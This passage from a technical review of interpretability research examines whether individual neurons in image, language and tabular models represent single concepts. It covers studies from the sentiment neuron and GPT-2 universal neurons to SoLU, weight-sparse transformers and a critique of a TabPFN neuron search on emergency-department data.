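The result also may not extend to other layers. After their convolutional layers, AlexNet and VGG-16 have fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole picture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that the hidden units in two such layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. Images generated to activate one of these units as strongly as possible repeatedly showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

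### What changes the number of detectors

Zhou and colleagues compared many networks and found that the training task made a large difference to the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because a scene contains several objects and recognising them helps to identify the scene. Networks trained without human labels, for example to put the pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its inputs contained no colour. These results fit the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a concept gets its own neuron only if it matters enough for the task.

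Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer in a modified AlexNet, from 256 to 768 units, produced detectors for many more concepts but barely changed accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that either AlexNet could not separate any more concepts or more concepts would not have helped it classify scenes.

Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while slightly improving accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training, but they did not test this. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

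Detectors for objects and parts appeared gradually, starting after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Some units changed concept during training. For example, two units first detected roads, but later one detected cars and the other airplanes. Retraining a finished network on a new task also changes what some units detect. When a network trained to recognise objects was retrained to recognise scenes, 139 of its 256 units kept their concept, but one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

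### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example in language comes from a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with a 4,096-unit summary vector to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

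They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the 4,096 units, penalising the total absolute size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One unit's contribution stood out. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%.

Radford and colleagues did not compare the unit with random directions. The small gap between the two accuracies partly compensates for the missing comparison, because it means the other units could add little information about sentiment. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically overlaps any given axis by only about 1/64, so it would probably have done much worse than the unit.

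They also held the unit's value fixed while the network was writing. A value of 1 produced positive reviews and a value of −1 produced negative ones, although the negative reviews sometimes contained a positive sentence. The unit therefore affects what the network writes, in addition to being a good predictor of sentiment.

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why sentiment ended up in one unit, but they offer two possible reasons. Knowing whether a review is positive helps the network predict its words. The network also updates its summary by multiplying each coordinate separately, which may favour the axes as a ReLU does in an MLP. They add that a network trained on novels would be unlikely to represent the sentiment of a review so precisely. One such unit is little evidence about the other 4,095, and they did not estimate how many of those were interpretable.

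### Probing for a hundred concepts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, capital letters, compound terms and facts about people.

For each concept and layer they trained sparse probes with different limits on the number of neurons, from 256 down to one. They first selected the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated the process. They scored each probe on fresh examples by

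F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of flagged examples that really have the concept, and R (recall) is the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags. A probe with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64.

The early layers showed superposition, as with "social security". Compound terms are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so no two are ever present together. As further evidence, neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative offsets, which a network needs to pick out one of many overlapping concepts.

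Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the rotation test on the compound terms. The 50 most predictive neurons in a layer did better than the 50 most predictive of a set of random combinations. These neurons are polysemantic, so neurons can beat random combinations without being monosemantic. Likewise, the rotation test on AlexNet is evidence that concepts line up with the axes, but a unit that matches one concept may still respond to several others.

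In the middle layers, they found neurons for the general context of a passage, such as French, Go code or US patents. Their probes used activations averaged over a whole passage, so they also checked the candidates on every token to rule out neurons for something narrower, such as French nouns. They published 21 more examples of context neurons. They suggest that a model has dedicated neurons for context because context matters for predicting almost every word. A model must also infer context from many small clues, so the signal is often weak or partial, and interference from other concepts would do more harm.

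Among the exceptions, the French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many code neurons were inactive on comments within the code. Several neurons that seemed to represent types of athlete responded to anything about the sport, but the hockey neuron apparently represented Canada. Gurnee and colleagues think the context neurons are probably monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove, since a neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of text contains it. They don't estimate how many neurons are monosemantic.

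On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, mainly because of concepts such as programming languages and facts about people. Results for parts of speech and compound terms changed little with model size, and for some very simple properties of the text, single neurons worked best in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations. Larger models learn rarer concepts, so a fact about a person may get its own neuron only in a large enough model. Larger models may also split a concept that a smaller one represents as a single unit. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, making the larger model look less interpretable even though its neurons are more specific.

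Model size also affected how much a single neuron mattered. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons. Other neurons in the larger model probably carry much of the same information.

### Neurons that recur in separate training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a method that, unlike sparse probing, needs no labels. They compared models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. A neuron with a close counterpart in every other model probably represents something real about language, and they expected such neurons to be easier to interpret.

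They took five versions of GPT-2 medium and recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one model, they looked for the neuron j with the most similar activations in each of the other four models, and then did the same with random combinations of those models' neurons. The score is the difference between the two, averaged over the four models:

excess(i) = average over models of [max ρ(i, neuron) − max ρ(i, random direction)]

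Here ρ is the correlation between two sets of activations, so the score includes the comparison with random directions. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

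The universal neurons were inactive on most text and occasionally very active, which one would expect if each represented a single concept. The input to most other neurons had a kurtosis of about 3, as a random mixture of many concepts would.

Universal neurons also had large weights and strongly negative offsets. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of importance and monosemanticity, whereas the 2023 work interpreted a similar combination as a sign of superposition. The two interpretations are compatible, since the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy models also had negative offsets. The pattern is therefore poor evidence for either one unless researchers also check what activates the neuron.

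To find out what the universal neurons represent, the researchers inspected many of them and wrote several hundred automatic tests. Most fell into a few families:

- Neurons for a particular word or part of a word were the most common type and mainly appeared in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had one.
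- Neurons for the position of a token in the text were also concentrated near the start of the model, and neurons for the *previous* token were most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Neurons for grammatical properties, such as plurals and negation, appeared throughout.
- Neurons for topics and contexts included ones for medical writing, places in Canada and text in languages other than English.
- In the second half of the model, many neurons were easier to describe by their effect on the output. One raises the probability of numbers that could be years, and another lowers the probability of an opening bracket.

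The 1.3% figure is not an estimate of how many neurons are interpretable. Gurnee and colleagues say that universal neurons "usually" have a clear meaning, but do not give a number. Their method would also miss an interpretable neuron that appeared in only one of the five models. There are fewer concepts than neurons because many neurons are near duplicates. For example, at least 105 respond to the start of a text. The duplicates may not be exact, because neurons that respond to the same common concept could each respond to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

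*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and grew steadily in number, especially in the deeper layers. Over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. Removing them significantly increased the loss, so the models rely on them.

### Numbers in Llama

More recent work on larger models often studies one task at a time, and arithmetic is a popular choice because the right answer is always known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that as few as 1% of the neurons in an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B are enough for a circuit that closely reproduces the model's behaviour on arithmetic. One neuron in the first layer responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers that end in 8, and a third to numbers near 17 or 170. Later neurons combine such patterns into rules of thumb that each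 cover part of the problem.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) narrows the search to layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model has to add numbers both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays or hours, such as what month comes five months after October. The researchers gave each neuron in the layer a "write score" for each task and kept those that scored above 0.4 on addition, which were 28 of 14,336 neurons, or 0.2%.

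On the other tasks, 16 neurons passed the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. This overlap supports the paper's main claim that the model answers questions about calendars and clocks with the same base-10 addition it uses for plain numbers.

To test whether the 28 neurons were sufficient, the researchers set every other neuron in the layer to zero. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 86%, with most of the errors on larger numbers. They think the set is missing some neurons with long periods. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 7, 17 and 27, so it helps with the last digit, but the model needs longer periods to get the size of the answer right. They chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye, so the cut-off at 28 neurons doesn't reflect a natural boundary. The test also left the rest of the model intact, so the 28 neurons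 account for most of what this MLP layer contributes to addition, which is only part of the full computation.

Arora and colleagues looked for more specific neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They calculated how well these contributions predicted a property of the sum, and examined the best neurons by hand. They found one neuron in layer 21 for the last digit of the sum and another for whether the sum is odd or even, and one in layer 28 for the tens digit. Other researchers had found units for both digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a type of transcoder.

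Ordinary training can produce neurons that track precise concepts a person can name, such as the last digit of a sum, even though nobody designed them to. But the same neuron may respond to something quite different in ordinary prose, and testing it only on sums would not show this.

### Which concepts, which layers and how many

| Study | Network | Units that qualified | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
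| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 194 of 256 (76%), according to human raters | Rotation: 80% fewer concepts matched |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | VGG-16, last convolutional layer | At least 93 of 512 (18%), by IoU | New photographs, for the airplane unit |
| Radford and colleagues | Recurrent network | 1 of 4,096, for sentiment only | Changing the unit's value |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia, seven sizes | No estimate | Random directions, for compound terms |
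| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 medium, all layers | 1,253 of 98,304 (1.3%), by recurrence | Random directions, as part of the score |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 28 of 14,336 (0.2%), for addition only | Removing the layer's other neurons |

None of these percentages is the share of neurons that are monosemantic, and they don't show a decline from 76% in old image networks to 0.2% in a modern language model, because they measure different things. The 76% comes from raters who accepted any concept that fitted a unit's top patches, while the 0.2% comes from a search in Llama that considered only one task. The 18% and the 1.3% are closer to general counts, but the first depends on a list of visual concepts and the second on a neuron having counterparts in separately trained models.

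The **concepts** are more consistent. Most are common and useful for the network's task: objects in scenes, sentiment in reviews, the language of a text, frequent words, the digits of a sum. Knauer and Rodner's neurons in TabPFN extend the list to tabular data. The toy models predict this pattern, but it would also appear if researchers mainly tested concepts that are easy to think of and have plenty of examples, so it is weaker evidence for the prediction than it looks.

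The evidence on how interpretability changes with depth is harder to reconcile. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects dominate the later ones. Raters could interpret the largest share of units in the last convolutional layer. However, Elhage and colleagues reported that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in Inception v1. The discrepancy may be partly because the AlexNet raters saw only the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, which would hide the unit's weaker responses to other concepts.

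In language models, the first few layers contain both the clearest examples of superposition and most of the neurons for single words. Frequency could explain this, as a model may have enough neurons to give common words their own, but not enough to do the same for the far larger number of two-word phrases. The single-word neurons may also be less specific than they seem, since they could respond to rare phrases that the tests did not cover. Neurons for broader contexts, such as French or Go code, are mainly in the middle layers, and those that promote or suppress particular words are in the second half of the model.

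## What changes when training is designed for interpretable neurons

Ordinary training produces some interpretable neurons, but surveys of trained networks can't show whether it could easily have produced more. To find out, researchers have changed the training and compared the result with an ordinary network of similar quality. Jermyn and colleagues changed the initial biases in toy models. Others have since tried to make neurons more or less interpretable in full language models.

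### Making neurons compete

A few months before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLPs. A common choice was GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that treats each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The factors that multiply the xᵢ add up to 1 across the layer, so when one neuron's input is much larger than the rest, the other neurons' factors are small. Suppose a layer of four neurons represents one concept as (4, 0, 0, 0) and another as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. This difference creates pressure during training to give a concept its own neuron.

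On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. With a layer normalisation added straight after it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on the roughly 20 passages that activated it most, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions.

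SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the team had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word.

The result suggests that ordinary training produces far fewer readable neurons than a network could have at the same performance. But Elhage and colleagues worried that SoLU had only hidden the other concepts. The raters saw activations from *before* the extra normalisation, which rescales the whole vector and can restore a concept that SoLU has shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that many more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the normalisation. He did this informally and knew which examples were which, but the pattern fits the other evidence, since performance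 fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out concepts and recovered when the normalisation restored them.

The team later warned that their rating method covers only strong activations and is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. The 35% figure for ordinary neurons has the same weakness, so it is best read as the share that *look* interpretable at first glance.

### Removing most of the connections

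SoLU changes how neurons respond, but each neuron can still read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream, as in an ordinary transformer. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which they trained models with nearly all of these connections missing. A model whose neurons have only a few connections is less able to spread one concept over many coordinates.

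After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, so the activations were somewhat sparse by design.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the residual stream an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few on as possible. They held anything switched off at its average activation. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those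 in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP produce two signals. One marks the position of an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, which the model uses to choose the closing mark.

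Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, so the circuit reflects at least part of how the model works.

Even so, not every unit was monosemantic. Only some units in the quotation-mark circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. In the harder tasks, several units often shared a concept and also had other functions.

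When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the largest dense ones.

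### Small circuits that the model may not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, he reports that the sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and that the circuits looked interpretable. He then checked whether the complete model worked in the same way, and found four reasons for doubt:

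- He invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- In the complete model, one attention head looked back strongly at the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining units ignored everything except names.
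- Some units changed their meaning. One was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.
- Some circuits failed on new examples. Drori searched for circuits using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. Many circuits simply chose the pronoun opposite to the second name. They failed when both people had the same gender, although the complete model was right 81% of the time.

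As Drori points out, these results count against the circuit search more than against sparse training. A search that is allowed to switch off thousands of units can build a new mechanism from the rest. Drori's search also set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones, though that would have meant about 100 units for choosing a pronoun.

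A commenter on the post, who appears to be from the original team, welcomed the work and found the evidence on changed meanings very clear. They were surprised by the result on setting unused units to zero, since their own experiments had generally favoured using averages. The original paper had already acknowledged that its circuits would fail a stricter test, in which unused units take the values they have on other, randomly chosen inputs instead of their averages.

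Another commenter described a similar problem in related work. If two units contribute +3 and −3 to an answer, they cancel out, but removing only the second raises the answer by 3. A search can exploit many such pairs to get almost any result with a few units. The commenter suspected, but had not checked, that recent work on circuits of ordinary neurons had the same problem. They proposed letting an adversary choose which unused units to remove, so that the circuit has to work whichever are removed.

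Evidence that does not depend on finding circuits also suggests that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to describe when each individual weight matters, then tests the descriptions on new data from the full training distribution. This method could interpret 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. A short description still could not capture most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models.

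### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tried the opposite. They believe that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow, and that this is part of why large models perform better. If so, suppressing such neurons might improve a small model too. They score a neuron's activation z on a given input by

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation and S² its variance. During training, they penalised roughly the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

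Models trained with the penalty were about 2% more accurate on average across three multiple-choice benchmarks than the same models without it. This is weak evidence, because the models trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps and every score on one of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, was below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. In the 410-million-parameter model, randomly dropping activations helped just as much as the penalty when the prompt contained no worked examples. The penalty also applied to the output of whole transformer blocks, so it acted on coordinates of the residual stream rather than on MLP neurons.

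The premise is doubtful as well. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and found the label, such as a language, for which each neuron scored highest. In larger models, these scores stood out less from the neuron's scores on all inputs. Removing a French neuron did far less harm in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model than in their smallest, which also fits the premise, though other neurons may have performed the same function.

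But φ measures how unusual an activation is, regardless of what caused it. A neuron that is at 0 for 99 inputs and at 10 for one input scores 98 on that input. If it later responds the same way to four unrelated concepts, each as rare, it will still score very high on them. The choice of labels matters too, because larger models may split a broad concept such as French among more specific neurons, which match the label less well. And if the number of neurons for whole languages stays the same as the model grows, a random sample will contain fewer of them.

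Other measurements do not show the decline. In the SoLU study, the share of ordinary neurons that looked interpretable was about a third in both the smallest and the largest model. Gurnee and colleagues' probes needed fewer neurons on average in larger models. Transcoder features that closely match a single neuron are also more common in larger models.

### Sparsity in current architectures

All these comparisons use ordinary training as a neutral baseline, but some standard components may already have some of the same effect as SoLU. Gated MLPs are one candidate. A gated neuron multiplies a gate, computed from an input g, by a second number u, so its activation is close to zero if either the gate or u is. Suppose the gate is a ReLU, and g and u are independent and normally distributed, as they might be before training. The neuron's activation then has a kurtosis of 18, compared with about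 5.4 for a plain ReLU neuron with a normally distributed input. It is therefore near zero more of the time, with rarer and more extreme peaks. The figure for SwiGLU would differ because its gate is smoother.

Gating also produces a larger output when the input is concentrated in fewer neurons. Once the gate is well open, doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation. If g and u are both (4, 0, 0, 0), the result is (16, 0, 0, 0). If both are (2, 2, 2, 2), the result is (4, 4, 4, 4), which is half as long even though the inputs had equal lengths. SoLU has a stronger form of this property, which Elhage and colleagues name as one that might reduce polysemanticity.

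Mixture-of-experts layers, the other candidate, divide an MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few. With 8 of 128 experts in use, about 94% of the layer's neurons contribute nothing to a given token. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could discourage superposition because the model does not use every weight for every token, but they did not test the idea.

The evidence that gating helps produce interpretable neurons is indirect. Arora and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing computations as SAE features, and the Llama model they studied has gated MLPs. This result is consistent with gating favouring sparse neurons, but the model's size or training data could also explain it. Gating isn't necessary for interpretable neurons, since Pythia and GPT-2 have plain MLPs and still developed neurons for French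 and for individual words.

Sparse activations also aren't necessarily interpretable. A mixture-of-experts layer switches neurons off in groups, so a neuron in an expert that mostly handles code could still respond to several unrelated things within code. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes units that are rarely active from units that have few connections, and gating and experts only make units rarely active. In his team's experiments, a moderate limit on the number of active units improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but a stricter limit made it worse.

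A direct test would compare the neurons of gated and plain models that were otherwise alike. Shazeer trained such models in 2020 to compare their performance, but did not examine their neurons.

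## How a search over every neuron and concept works

The choice of score can determine what a neuron search finds. Knauer and Rodner published all the formulas for their January 2026 search and the scores of the winning pairs, so readers can check how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the scoring.

### The model and the patients

The search is run on the neurons inside TabPFN, the model for tabular data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million artificial datasets (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). A program generated these datasets from random networks of causes and effects. Given a real table in which only some rows have answers, the trained model predicts the missing ones in a single pass, without changing its weights.

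Knauer and Rodner gave TabPFN records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital, which Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had prepared for *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning*. The 64 input columns cover what staff know when a patient arrives, such as age, heart rate, main complaint, earlier visits and chronic illnesses. TabPFN had to predict the answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient would die in hospital, move to intensive care within 12 hours, have a "critical outcome" (either of those two), or be admitted to the hospital. Its AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, about as good as the best models Xie and colleagues had tried.

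The concepts were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), at three levels of detail. For example, R570 is cardiogenic shock, R57 is shock in general, and R is the whole group of signs and symptoms. The lowest level had 5,684 codes, the middle had 1,239 and the top had 24, for a total of 6,947.

TabPFN saw only artificial tables during training, so it can't have learned what heart failure is. If part of the network tracks heart failure, it does so through some pattern in this table's columns that correlates with it. Pythia's French neuron, by contrast, came from training on French text.

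Each TabPFN layer combines information across the columns of a row, then across rows, and then applies an MLP. The "neurons" in the search are the residual-stream coordinates after each layer, not the hidden neurons of the MLPs. There are 2,304 of them (12 layers × 192 coordinates).

These coordinates are far from independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so coordinate 49 after layer 8 is probably similar to coordinate 49 after layer 7.

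### From activations to ranks

The search starts with two matrices that have one row per patient. A has 2,304 columns of activations, and B has 6,947 columns of ones and zeros that show which codes each patient has. This makes about 16 million pairs of a coordinate and a code. For each pair, Knauer and Rodner estimate the mutual information:

I(a, b) = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activation a reduces uncertainty about the label b. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, and a coordinate is high in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900. Uncertainty about heart failure is 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) without the coordinate and 0.212 on average with it. The mutual information is the difference, 0.113 nats, so knowing the coordinate removes about a third of the uncertainty.

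Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are unrelated, and it doesn't assume a particular form of relationship. A coordinate that falls when a patient has heart failure can score as well as one that rises. So can one that takes middling values for patients with heart failure and extreme values for everyone else. This suits coordinates of the residual stream, which have no natural "off" value, but a high score doesn't imply that the coordinate is active for the concept in the ordinary sense.

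Raw mutual information favours common codes, because it can never exceed the initial uncertainty. For a code that one patient in ten has, the maximum is 0.33 nats. For a code that one patient in 1,000 has, it is 0.008. Knauer and Rodner therefore replace the raw value with a rank. For each code, they calculate what fraction of all N coordinates have at least as much mutual information with it as coordinate i does:

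p_tail = (number of coordinates that score at least as high) / N

surprisal = −ln(p_tail)

Surprisal measures how salient a coordinate is for a code. A coordinate ranked r-th out of 2304 has a surprisal of ln(2304/r), which is 7.74 for first place, 5.44 for tenth, and 0.69 for the middle rank. An unrelated coordinate would average about 1.

Ranking makes rare and common codes comparable, but it discards the strength of the association. Unless there is a tie, the top coordinate for every code has a surprisal of 7.74, whether that coordinate removes half the uncertainty about the code or almost none. Knauer and Rodner report that some pairs reached this maximum, but with 6,947 codes, thousands of pairs would reach it even if every activation were random noise.

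Chance matches are a bigger problem for very rare codes. If only one of 1,000 patients has a code, an unrelated coordinate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking its highest value on that patient. About two of the 2,304 coordinates would therefore do so by luck and look like perfect detectors.

### Selectivity depends on the list of codes

A coordinate can rank highly for heart failure because it ranks highly for everything, for instance if it tracks how ill a patient is. The second score is meant to exclude such cases. It is the share of a coordinate's total surprisal that comes from one code:

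selectivity = (surprisal for code j) / (sum of surprisals for all C codes)

If a coordinate's surprisal is 7.74 for one code and 1 for each of the others, its selectivity among the 24 top-level codes is 7.74/30.74, or 0.25. With the same pattern among the 1,239 middle-level codes, it is 0.006. The coordinate is equally specialised in both cases, but the second total includes more codes. Knauer and Rodner point out that shorter lists tend to give higher values, so their highest selectivities can only be interpreted relative to a list of 24 codes.

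An older measure doesn't have this dependence. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scored units in image networks by

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 4 and 1 scores 0.6, however many classes make up the rest. But this index needs activations that are never negative and classes that don't overlap. TabPFN's coordinates can be negative, and one patient can have many diagnoses.

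The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet. Those based on a unit's strongest activations, or on differences between class averages, suggested that some units were highly selective for objects. A stricter measure, which counts how many pictures of an object activate a unit more strongly than any picture of something else, showed low selectivity.

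No measure can account for concepts missing from the list. If the list contains only diagnoses, a coordinate that tracks the patient's age could have high selectivity for an age-related disease. The Jennifer Aniston cell raised the same difficulty. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that the cell would also have fired for 50 to 150 other images if the patient had seen them.

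### What the p-value tests

With 16 million pairs, some will score high by chance, so Knauer and Rodner calculate how often each score would occur if no coordinate had a special relationship with any code.

For the surprisal, this is p_tail. For the selectivity, they assume a coordinate's surprisals for different codes are independent. The shares of the total then behave like the pieces of a stick broken at C − 1 random points. The first piece is longer than s only if all C − 1 breaks fall in the remaining length of 1 − s, which has probability (1 − s)^(C−1). With 24 codes, a selectivity above 0.5 has a probability of 0.5²³, or about one in eight million.

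They take the smaller of the two probabilities and multiply it by the number of tests, two for each pair. This is a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery across the whole search:

p = min( 2NC · min( p_tail, (1 − s)^(C−1) ), 1 )

Surprisal can never make a pair significant under this formula, because the smallest possible p_tail is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Selectivity therefore effectively decides which pairs are significant, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

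The published p-values fit the formula only if C is 24 in the exponent, the number of top-level codes, and 6,947 in the correction, the number of codes at all three levels. This is defensible because the selectivity compares codes within one level, while the search covered all three. With this correction, a pair needs a selectivity of about 0.59 to be significant. If the correction counted only the 24 top-level codes, 0.47 would be enough.

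### The four winning pairs

The two scores are usually highest for different pairs. Knauer and Rodner first keep the pairs on the *Pareto front*, where any other pair with a higher value on one score has a lower value on the other. They then rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and choose the pair with the highest sum, called the "knee". In the intensive-care task, for example, a pair with a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73 has a sum of about 0.79 + 1 = 1.79. A pair with the maximum surprisal but a selectivity of only 0.30 would have a sum of 1 + 0.41 = 1.41.

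| Task | Coordinate | Code | Rank for that code | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 49, layer 8 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 62, layer 1 | V, transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

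The ranks can be calculated from the published surprisals. Two of the four pairs are significant. The result for death in hospital depends on the correction, because counting only the 24 top-level codes would lower its p-value from 0.89 to about 0.003. The selectivity of 0.30 in the last row is barely above the 0.25 that any top-ranked coordinate would have if its other surprisals were average.

Knauer and Rodner conclude that some coordinates are moderately salient and selective, but none is a grandmother cell, since the highest selectivity is 0.73. Most coordinates are neither salient nor selective for any code.

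They interpret a pair by listing the three input columns that share the most information with the coordinate among patients who have the code. For coordinate 49, these are recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the nurse's rating of urgency. The researchers suggest that the coordinate may represent signs of a chest injury from a transport accident, which would usually require admission. But the same columns matter for patients who were never in an accident. The urgency rating was the second most important variable in a model that Xie and colleagues trained to predict admission, and oxygen saturation was in the top ten. A coordinate that tracks the need for admission would probably have a similar list.

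Knauer and Rodner also suggest why only two tasks gave significant results. Death in hospital may depend on many interacting factors, while fairly fixed referral rules may govern intensive care and admission. This doesn't explain the result for the critical outcome, which is nearly the same task as intensive care. In the training data of Xie and colleagues, 19,791 of the 21,048 visits with a critical outcome (94%) involved a transfer to intensive care. Yet the intensive care task gave a p-value of two in a million for congenital malformations in the last layer, while the critical outcome task gave a p-value of 1 for transport accidents in the first layer. If coordinate 113 had a stable link to congenital malformations, that link should have appeared in both tasks.

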